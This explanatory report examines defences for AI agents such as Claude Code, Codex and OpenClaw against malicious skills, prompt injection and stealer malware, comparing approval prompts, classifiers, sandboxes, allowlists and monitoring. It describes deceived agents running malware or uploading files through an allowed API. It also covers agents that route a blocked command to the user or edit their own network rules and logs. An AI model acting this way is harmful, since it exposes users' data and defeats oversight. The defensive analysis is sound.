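An approval prompt makes an attack run through an agent visible to the user. Someone who asked for a video summary and sees a request to download an unknown program has a reason to stop. Without the prompt, the first sign the user sees may be the malware's fake password window.

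The approval prompt also doesn't depend on the model's judgment, because the software around the model enforces the permission rules. Text that persuades the model can't change what the software allows. In Claude Code, a project's own settings file can't turn on bypass mode, which matters when a stranger wrote the project. OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and folder, and won't run the command if the agent changes it after asking.

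Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users probably reject most of those plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% rate is some evidence that they read plans, but not that they would spot an attack.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

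Users approve the other 97% of the prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, and its totals imply this breakdown:

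| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have blocked a command on its own, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added only 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic published this result to justify changing Claude Code's default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no projects or passwords of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. But a fake prerequisite looks much more harmless than the commands in the test.

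The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

A similar pattern appears in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Habit seems to weaken both code review and command approval, although the two tasks differ.

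Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

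Smaller studies found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents, 80 of which involved actions that ran with automatic approval.

Even an attentive user may not understand the prompt. In 31 of those 290 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run. Many malicious skills work this way. ClickFix victims run commands they can't understand, and approving an agent's request takes much less effort than running a command by hand.

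### When the agent vouches for the command

Before the approval prompt appears, the agent may have told the user that the step is necessary. If the agent took this explanation from a malicious skill, the user is judging the command by the attacker's account of it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that this differs from ordinary deception because the trusted agent carries out the harmful action itself, so the victim doesn't need to hold a false belief for long.

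Few studies have measured whether people notice a compromised agent. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants watched agents face six types of privacy and security attack, which often succeeded. Afterwards, the participants were about as willing to delegate tasks as before. The researchers suspect that some didn't realise they had seen an attack. The study measured trust in agents, not the ability to spot attacks, so it gives no detection rate.

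Refusing once may not prevent an installation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that agents look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. This is useful when the task is genuine. But an agent that still trusts a malicious skill can propose a different command for the same installation, and the user may approve it after correctly refusing the first.

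### Fewer prompts with more information

An agent can reserve approval prompts for risky actions by working inside a sandbox and asking only when it needs to leave. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stay in the sandbox. The other 720 would still interrupt the user, about once every 14 actions.

*Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that limits "Always Allow" to a defined area, such as a particular set of files, instead of giving an agent unrestricted use of a tool. Participants used the button more with ConLeash, but each approval granted less access. This limits what a later attack can reach, but it doesn't help if the first command the user approves is malicious.

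Another proposal is to show the raw command instead of the agent's description. Most products already do this, usually on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. The raw command protects the user from a misleading summary, but it doesn't show what a downloaded script contains, and attackers often encode their commands.

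An approval prompt could also explain how the command relates to the agent's earlier steps. The most detailed of four designs in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows the details of the action, the relevant policy, related earlier steps and their combined effect. This could help against theft without malware, in which reading a settings file and contacting a server may each look normal.

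The approval prompt could also show where the instruction came from, which OpenClaw's description of its panel doesn't mention. Software can't identify exactly which text influenced a model, but the prompt could list the outside files and pages the agent had read since the user's last message. In the Downloads-folder attack, this list would have included an AGENTS.md file that the user had probably never seen. The list would be less useful against a fake prerequisite, because that instruction comes from a skill the user chose.

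### Automatic reviewers

Automated reviewers take over most of the approval decisions that people find tiresome. In Claude Code's auto mode, the software first applies the user's own rules, then lets the agent read files and edit the project. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

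According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier does see CLAUDE.md, a project's instruction file for Claude, so users need to be careful about who can edit that file. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from downloading and running code and from sending sensitive data to outside servers.

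Codex's optional reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise need approval. It considers both the risk and what the user asked for. OpenClaw also has an optional reviewer, which it recommends for coding agents. This reviewer receives information including the command, the folder and the machine, but not the conversation, according to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*. The attacker's pretext therefore can't sway it, but it also can't tell whether the user wanted the command. When it is uncertain, it sends the command to a person as an ordinary approval prompt.

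Most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands from the tester study | Blocked 89% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten runs each | No attack succeeded | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic |
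| Codex | The same 72 scenarios | 5.83% succeeded, against 19.03% without the reviewer or sandbox | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic |
| Codex | Artificial prompt-injection cases | Denied 99.3% | OpenAI |

The Trajectory Labs result provides little evidence of how well Claude Code's classifier works, because the newest Claude models followed only 0.09% of the attacks without it. Attacks succeeded more often against Codex without its protections, which reduced the success rate by about 70%. The scenarios weren't tuned to any of the models tested, and Anthropic's description of them doesn't mention skills. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

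Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Reviewers are especially weak when the attacker has deceived the user. Codex's reviewer can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. In the Mac infection through Cursor, the user had apparently asked the agent to run the attacker's program, so a reviewer that gives weight to such requests might have allowed it. Claude Code's classifier never approves sending secrets outside, even on request. That rule should prevent a leak like the one in Anthropic's internal exercise, in which a colleague's email led Claude to send off cloud keys.

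Some malicious actions also look routine. Claude Code's classifier normally allows the agent to install packages that a project lists as requirements, so it may allow a malicious package on that list. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and do not expect any reviewer of this kind to provide guarantees.

### Warnings about pasted commands

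An operating system can intervene when the user, rather than the agent, runs the command. In March 2026, Apple introduced a warning about commands pasted into Terminal. The warning lists chat agents among the sources of such commands, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026), so Apple evidently had something like the agent-relayed attack in mind.

Security researcher Patrick Wardle analyzed the feature in *No Paste for You!* (2026) and found that, before a paste goes through, a background program receives the text and the identities of the apps it is coming from and going to. The feature is off if the user has disabled System Integrity Protection, which guards the Mac's system files. Apple also doesn't let other companies' security tools receive these paste events, so Wardle's free tool, BlockBlock, has to watch for the paste shortcut instead.

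The macOS paste warning appears only for people who don't regularly use Terminal, according to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, so many programmers who use coding agents won't see it. Other users can click "Paste Anyway", and Apple gives no figures for how many do. Attackers have also avoided the warning by switching to Script Editor.

Claude Code often runs inside Terminal. If it suggests a command and the user copies it into a second Terminal window, the warning may not appear, because the text didn't come from a website, chat app or email.

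macOS separately blocks commands and scripts that contain known malware, and its alert for this offers no "Paste Anyway" button. This check could also stop a script that an agent runs, but a new stealer may get past it.

### Which attacks each measure addresses

| Measure | Agent-run attack | Agent-relayed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each command | Yes, but people approve most dangerous commands | No |
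| Fewer prompts, with wider context | Probably better than frequent prompts | No |
| Automatic reviewer | Yes, with the best test results | No |
| Warning about pasted commands | No, because the agent doesn't paste | Yes, mainly for occasional Terminal users |
| Blocking known malware | Yes, if it recognises the script | Yes, if it recognises the command or script |

Blocking an agent from running a malicious command can lead it to pass the command to the user instead. Anthropic says that a user who wants an action the classifier never approves must leave auto mode or run the command personally. An agent that still believes the attacker's pretext might suggest that the user run it, and the user would then do so without a reviewer.

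A reviewer could close part of this gap by checking the commands an agent recommends as well as those it runs. Claude Code's classifier already reviews messages that one agent sends to another, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't list messages to the user among the things the classifier checks.

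## What limits the damage once an agent is deceived?

A deceived agent can steal only the data it can reach, and can send it only to servers the computer lets it connect to. The surest ways to limit the damage are to run the agent on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable and to block connections to unknown servers, though both make the agent less useful. Neither helps much if the agent persuades its user to run the malicious command on another computer. Blocking unknown servers also doesn't stop the agent from downloading malware hosted on a widely allowed site such as GitHub.

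David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special rights that someone without those rights tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model can still be tricked, so David C wants developers to limit what the model can do with safeguards outside it, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is too high.

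Official advice now starts from the same assumption. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in five countries. That guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), tells organisations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work or home computer. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by a Singapore government agency, gives much the same advice, though it draws partly on Microsoft's experience.

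OpenClaw's *Security* describes the software more favourably, as having "conservative defaults". On an ordinary computer, its central program, the Gateway, accepts connections only from that computer, and most chat channels send an unknown person a pairing code instead of acting on the message. These defaults keep strangers from talking to the agent, but they don't limit what it does after it reads a stranger's skill. Commands run without restriction, which OpenClaw calls the chosen default for trusted personal assistants.

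### Sandboxes

With a sandbox, the operating system blocks forbidden actions even when the model has been deceived. Claude Code's built-in sandbox blocks the network by default, so a malicious installer inside it can't fetch its main program or upload anything. Anthropic says users saw 84% fewer approval prompts after it added the sandbox, but it gives no figure for attacks stopped.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. MCP servers and hooks (commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments) also run outside it, without restriction. In a theft without malware, an agent could read a key file with one tool and open a web address with another, and the sandbox would not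 restrict either step. Anthropic therefore recommends putting the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper of its own if Claude works unattended.

OpenClaw's sandbox is stricter than Claude Code's, but users have to turn it on. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the standard version, which runs the agent's tools in a Linux container without a network connection. By default the tools get an empty workspace instead of the user's files, and OpenClaw refuses to attach the folders that usually hold cloud and SSH keys. This would have worked against ClawHavoc's Mac skills because the command couldn't have fetched the script, and AMOS, a Mac program, doesn't run on Linux. The script in the cloned Paperclip skills did run on Linux, but there would have been little in the container for it to steal.

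Package installations fail in a sandbox without a network, and the standard container doesn't include Node, which many skills need. A user can build a custom container or use OpenClaw's "elevated" mode to let chosen tools run outside the sandbox. Using elevated mode to install a skill's prerequisite removes the sandbox's protection at the step a fake prerequisite exploits. Another setting sandboxes every session except the agent's main one.

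The sandbox doesn't cover plugins either, because they run inside the Gateway, which always stays outside the sandbox. Sandboxing therefore wouldn't contain the malicious plugins that succeeded every time in tests by Niu and colleagues.

Niu and colleagues also measured how much isolation helps. Across 406 attack tasks and five models, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on standard OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version, which separates the Gateway from the program that runs tools, and 34.9% on the hardened variant SeClaw. Separating processes seems to achieve little on its own. But the researchers planted their fake credentials in the agent's own workspace, which a sandbox has to let the agent read, so the test understates how well a sandbox protects passwords elsewhere on the computer.

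A container shares the core of its operating system with the computer it runs on, and IMDA warns that an attacker can sometimes break out. IMDA also recommends testing the restrictions by asking the agent to do something forbidden, because a written network rule may not be in force.

### Separate machines and accounts

Microsoft recommends that anyone who insists on running OpenClaw at least use a virtual machine or a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work. It also recommends giving the agent its own accounts and only non-sensitive data, and expecting to wipe and rebuild the machine regularly. A stealer may still run on such a machine, but it won't find the user's browser sessions, keychain or wallets.

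Anthropic's Cowork uses a virtual machine on the user's own computer to run the code that Claude writes. The virtual machine has its own Linux system and can access the folder the user has chosen and the folder with Claude's settings. Passwords stay outside it. Anthropic chose this design because most Cowork users can't judge a shell command, so asking them for approval would protect them less than it protects programmers.

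Anthropic has since moved some parts back out of the virtual machine. At first the agent ran inside, so Cowork stopped working when the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent out and left only code execution inside, a change it says made little difference to security. It also moved out the local MCP servers, partly because some of them have to communicate with programs on the user's computer. A malicious local MCP server, such as one of FakeGit's imitations, would therefore run outside the isolation. Anthropic leaves the choice of MCP servers to administrators, who should treat them like any other software.

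An agent can also run on a temporary machine that is deleted after the task, along with any program the attacker installed on it. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, software from the internet company Cloudflare that runs OpenClaw this way in a small virtual machine in the cloud. But Moltworker stores the agent's data separately so that it survives restarts, and a poisoned memory file could survive too.

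The main drawback of running the agent on a separate machine is that it loses access to the user's files and accounts. People install a personal assistant so that it can read their mail and calendar, and the separate machine protects them less as they connect more accounts to it. IMDA describes this trade-off between safety and helpfulness as unavoidable. It suggests using several agents with narrow jobs, such as one for the calendar and another for programming, so that deceiving one doesn't expose everything.

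The six agencies and Anthropic disagree about how much access agents should have. The agencies would keep agents away from sensitive work. Anthropic, which sells agents, writes that it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. It argues that organisations lose more by not using agents as the agents improve, provided that something outside the model limits the damage. The agencies' rule is safer for an organisation that has no engineers to build such limits, but it excludes much of what people want agents for.

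Isolation protects only the machine the agent runs on. A user may talk to an isolated OpenClaw agent through Telegram on an ordinary laptop. If the agent reports that a skill needs a component and sends a command to install it, the user may well run that command on the laptop.

### Limits on outgoing connections

The attack needs the network to download the malware and upload the stolen data, and many stealers also contact a control server in between. A blocklist stops connections to known bad addresses. Unit 42 reports that attackers were still using one of the AMOS servers more than three months after researchers had published its address. A blocklist would therefore have stopped the skills that used that server. It would probably have missed cluw, the stealer that two skills installed in May, because its server was new. An allowlist permits connections only to named destinations and would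 have blocked both servers.

However, a developer's allowlist has to include GitHub, which hosts FakeGit's malicious archives. Island reports that the malware also fetches further encrypted parts from GitHub once it starts. Stolen data can also be sent out through a popular service. One group of ClawHub skills sent the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets through Telegram, which many OpenClaw users have to allow because they use it to talk to their agent.

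Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

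Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the site can do, including file uploads to a stranger's account. It fixed the problem with a second filter that inspects requests to its API and passes only those that carry the user's own session token. The same approach could restrict an agent's GitHub downloads to a company's own repositories. But someone has to write such rules for each service, and the filter has to decrypt the traffic, which gives it access to every secret in it.

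The filter can also have faults. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software held up, but the filter Anthropic wrote itself failed. Ready-made lists of allowed sites also need checking. Docker, whose sandboxes can run Claude Code in a small virtual machine, warns that its default list contains broad entries that cover many Google services besides AI.

IMDA says the agent must not be able to change the filter, wherever the filter runs. An agent that can edit its own network rules or switch off its own logging isn't contained, because a malicious skill can include instructions to do so.

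An allowlist suits coding agents better than browser agents. A coding agent needs to reach a few package libraries and code hosts, whereas a browser agent like Perplexity's Comet has to visit whatever site the user names. A short allowlist would have blocked the upload in the PleaseFix attack, but it would also have blocked most ordinary browsing.

A rule for the whole computer or office network would also cover commands that the user runs, but it restricts everyone's normal work.

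### Keeping secrets out of reach

An agent can often use a service without holding its key. In the arrangement IMDA recommends, the agent sends its request with a placeholder where the key belongs. A separate program, which the agent can't control, checks the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key from a secure store, and forwards the request. A skill that searches the agent's settings finds the placeholder, which is useless outside this arrangement.

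Claude Code's cloud sessions handle GitHub in a similar way. The user's token stays outside the virtual machine, and a proxy issues limited credentials for use inside it. In Cowork, the virtual machine holds a token for the current session only, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

Such replacement credentials usually expire quickly, but this gives only limited protection. A token valid for an hour is useless to someone who buys it the next day, but a thief who logs in after eight minutes, the average in Elastic's cases, still has 52 minutes to use it. The token's permissions matter more. A thief whose stolen token can only read one repository sees only that repository, but can publish malicious code if the token carries the developer's full rights.

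Brokered credentials also don't prevent misuse through the agent. In a scenario that the six agencies describe, a company lets an agent handle purchasing, with access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent without needing to see a key. IMDA therefore wants a person to approve anything expensive or irreversible, through a control outside the prompt.

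Some secrets stay exposed even with a careful setup. A skill that calls an outside service from a sandbox needs a key, and if the user puts the key in the sandbox, a malicious skill can read it. Brokering the agent's keys doesn't protect the cookies in the user's own browser, which a stealer running under the same account can copy. Few home users will do the work of setting up brokering. IMDA says common standards for giving agents fine-grained access are still in development.

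Agents also write secrets into their own logs. Kramer suggests that companies use a list of the files coding agents leave on disk to decide which need tighter access and which to delete sooner. Deleting old transcripts has little downside beyond losing the convenience of resuming old conversations.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from triggering actions

Sandboxes and network rules limit what a deceived agent can do. Some researchers instead build agents in which hostile text can mislead the model but cannot determine which actions the agent takes.

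David C relays a rule from a discussion on X that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation has no right to open files on the user's computer, so Comet would lose that right as soon as it read the invitation, and the PleaseFix attack would fail.

Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is similar. In one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

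- it reads text that an outsider may have written;
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. A local agent that runs on default settings with a skill from a public registry has all three. Running the agent on a separate machine without valuable data removes the second, and a sandbox without a network largely removes the third. The rule is less helpful against a relayed lure. A chatbot that can only read the web satisfies it, but the user who follows the chatbot's advice has private data, a network connection and the right to install software.

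CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, enforces the separation with ordinary software. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an address or a date, but it can't use any tools. An interpreter then runs the program and checks each action against fixed rules. Text in an email can still supply a wrong date, but it can't add a step that opens a key file.

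The interpreter also tracks where data may go, which is called information-flow control. Suppose *R(x)* is the set of people and services allowed to see a piece of data *x*. If the agent combines *x* and *y* into *z*, the permitted readers are those allowed to see both:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

The interpreter sends *z* to a recipient *r* only if *r* belongs to *R(z)*. Suppose only the user and Amazon are allowed to see a cloud key, and only the user and a colleague are allowed to see a report. If the agent writes a summary from both, only the user is allowed to see it, so the interpreter blocks any attempt to email it to the colleague or an attacker. But restrictions accumulate, so an agent that mixes everything it reads soon produces text it can't send to anyone, and the user has to keep granting exceptions.

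CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's everyday agent tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss is small, but in most of these tasks the user's request implies the steps. When the steps are in untrusted text, such as installation notes or a skill, CaMeL either can't do the task or has to treat the text as trusted, and then any fake prerequisite it contains becomes part of the plan.

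Debenedetti and colleagues also exclude attacks that only change what the model tells its user. A lure relayed by an agent is one such attack.

Other designs give up more flexibility. A 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and other researchers describes six patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. In the strictest, the model can only choose from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results, which might suit a customer-service bot that can send a password-reset link. In another, the agent commits to its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. A third gives each document to its own isolated model, which may return only a restricted answer such as yes or no. These patterns work well for a narrow job, but OpenClaw's users want an agent that can do almost anything.

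Niu and colleagues compared SeClaw, an OpenClaw-like agent with such protections, with standard OpenClaw on the attacks that each protection was meant to stop. Attack success was 14 percentage points lower when the contexts of different tasks were kept apart, 12 points lower when output was checked for leaked secrets, and 9 points lower when actions had to be authorised. These gains are modest, and SeClaw's protections don't provide the full separation that CaMeL does.

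SeClaw's protections made some attacks easier. On OpenClaw, agents wrote notifications as free text and could leave out a password. SeClaw replaced the free text with a form with a required message field, and some models filled in the real password. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted documents 71% of the time on SeClaw, up from 58% on OpenClaw. With GPT-5.4, however, the overall attack success rate fell from 69.7% to 21.9%. A company that adds such protections should therefore test them with the model it uses.

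### Monitoring the computer

Endpoint detection software records which programs start, what they read and where they connect, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like an attack. It can in principle catch all three variants because it monitors the whole computer. But an agent's normal activity also looks suspicious. A coding agent opens shells and downloads scripts many times a day, which would almost certainly indicate an attack if an office program did it.

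Microsoft gives security teams searches that find computers running OpenClaw, list rarely installed skills and show when the agent starts a shell or a download tool. The teams then have to separate expected automation from other activity. Microsoft suggests looking first at cases where the new process also accesses stored credentials, installs packages or contacts an unusual destination.

An attacker with the agent's credentials is harder to spot, because the activity passes through legitimate services and looks like ordinary automation. The six agencies say that audit logs also record such actions under the name of a trusted agent. In one of their examples, an agent that installs security updates has broad rights over files. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs.

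The infection through Cursor went from downloading the malware to uploading the stolen data in under two minutes, so an analyst who reads an alert an hour later can only help with the clean-up. Software therefore has to block the action automatically, which means false alarms interrupt people's work.

Better signals come from files that only certain programs should open. Kramer provides rules for common monitoring tools that watch the places where agents keep their tokens, settings and transcripts. An unfamiliar program that reads several agents' login files is probably a stealer. The rules work less well for theft without malware, where the agent may be reading its own files. A decoy key would give clearer evidence, because no genuine task uses it and any attempt to do so is suspicious. Anthropic did something similar after its phishing exercise. Staff discussed the working prompt in Slack,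 realised that internal agents read Slack, and added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

David C suggests watching for failed actions, since attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection before it works. This may help against someone who attacks one company's own system, but not against a skill publisher who tests on a private copy of OpenClaw.

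Strong isolation also hides activity from monitoring. Companies that tested Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect its contents. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is different from live monitoring. A company therefore has to choose, for each group of employees, between confining the agent and monitoring it.

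When the user runs a relayed command, monitoring works much as it does for ordinary ClickFix, because the shell starts from a terminal and the agent's activity doesn't hide it. A company that already has monitoring rules for ClickFix needs nothing new for this variant.

### What can outlast the removed skill

Deleting a malicious skill doesn't undo what it did. The attacker may have left instructions or programs in several places:

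- Scheduled jobs. Unit 42 found early ClawHub skills, posing as automatic updaters, that registered a recurring job. It kept the connection to the attacker's server open after the user had removed the skill.
- Memory files, which the agent loads again at each start. IMDA gives an example with two harmless-looking notes. One tells the agent to gather all financial data in one place when it writes a report, and the other to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Together they leak the data weeks later.
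- Agent settings. A session that can write to Claude Code's settings folders can add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers, and these run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program.
- Project files. Docker warns that build files, editor tasks and Git hooks can run code later, outside the sandbox in which an agent changed them. Git hooks don't appear in the list of changes that programmers normally review.
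- Online accounts. According to Microsoft, attackers can keep access through a new app permission or a tool that remains permanently approved. Rebuilding the computer doesn't remove a permission that the online service stores.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let such files run too early. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a stranger's project to review it, and the project's settings contained a hook. Claude Code read the settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran before the user answered. Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user answers.

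Niu and colleagues tested 60 attacks on memory and settings. On standard OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 10.0% with Claude Opus 4.6. SeClaw audits memory and can restore earlier snapshots, but the success rate of the attacks these features were meant to stop fell by only about one percentage point. Most of SeClaw's gain came from a settings file with fewer options, which made six of the ten attacks on settings impossible. With Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded more often on SeClaw (31.7%) than on standard OpenClaw (10.0%). Removing options therefore did more than searching for bad entries, and an automatic audit isn't a reliable way to find a poisoned memory.

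### Recovery

The response has to deal with both the stolen credentials and the compromised computer. A sensible order, combining advice from several of these organisations, is:

1. Isolate the computer and stop the agent. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* also tells users to close any outside access to the Gateway and disable risky chat channels, so that nobody can keep sending it instructions.
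2. Save the evidence before restarting or cleaning anything. GitHub's *Responding to security incidents* recommends exporting logs and copying affected files first. This is urgent with OpenClaw, which by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that, as IMDA notes, the computer empties at each restart. The conversation transcripts are in a different folder and are worth saving too.
3. Use a clean device to end browser sessions and cancel app permissions, API tokens and cloud and developer credentials, as Island advises, then change the passwords. Anything typed on the infected computer may go straight to the thief.
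4. Check the accounts for changes made in the meantime, such as new access keys, app permissions or altered code. Tell colleagues who share a project, because a malicious settings file can spread to them through the repository.
5. Rebuild the computer and restore only what someone has checked. Then inspect the memory files, hooks, scheduled jobs, MCP settings and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, or start with empty ones.

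OpenClaw's instructions cover the Gateway and its keys, logs and recent settings changes, but don't mention browser sessions, memory files or instruction files. A user who followed only these instructions after an AMOS infection could leave the thief logged in to other accounts and a poisoned memory file in place.

Microsoft explains that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's working state without its credentials, while a backup of the whole OpenClaw folder includes both. Restoring the full backup can bring back keys that the thief already has. Either backup can restore malicious instructions if it was made after the attack began, so the date of the first infection matters. Island recommends an inventory of every skill and MCP server, with its source, version and file hash, so that a company can find out in minutes whether it installed one that researchers have just exposed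 as malicious.

Some losses are permanent. Nobody can recall a copied document or conversation log. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can't reset a stolen private key. They have to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

### Which defences help against which attack

| Defence | Agent-run attack | Agent-relayed attack | Theft without malware | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
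| Sandbox without a network | Stops the download and the upload | No, because the command runs outside it | Only if it also covers the agent's file and web tools | Installations fail |
| Separate machine and accounts | The stealer finds little | Only if the user runs the command there too | Limits the theft to what the agent was given | The agent can't use the person's own files and accounts |
| Allowlist for connections | Yes, unless an allowed site hosts the malware and accepts the upload | Only if it covers the user's programs too | Yes, unless an allowed site accepts the upload | Blocks useful sites |
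| Brokered credentials | Protects those keys, but not browser sessions | Protects those keys, but not browser sessions | The agent can't copy the keys but can still misuse them | Setup work, and not every service supports it |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Yes, if they treat the skill's text as untrusted | No | Yes, if they treat the text as untrusted | The agent can't follow outside instructions |
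| Endpoint monitoring | Partly, because normal agent activity looks similar | Yes, as for ordinary ClickFix | Weak without decoys or unusual destinations | False alarms, and it can't see inside a virtual machine |
| Cancelling sessions and tokens, then rebuilding | Limits later misuse | Limits later misuse | Limits later misuse | Lost working time |
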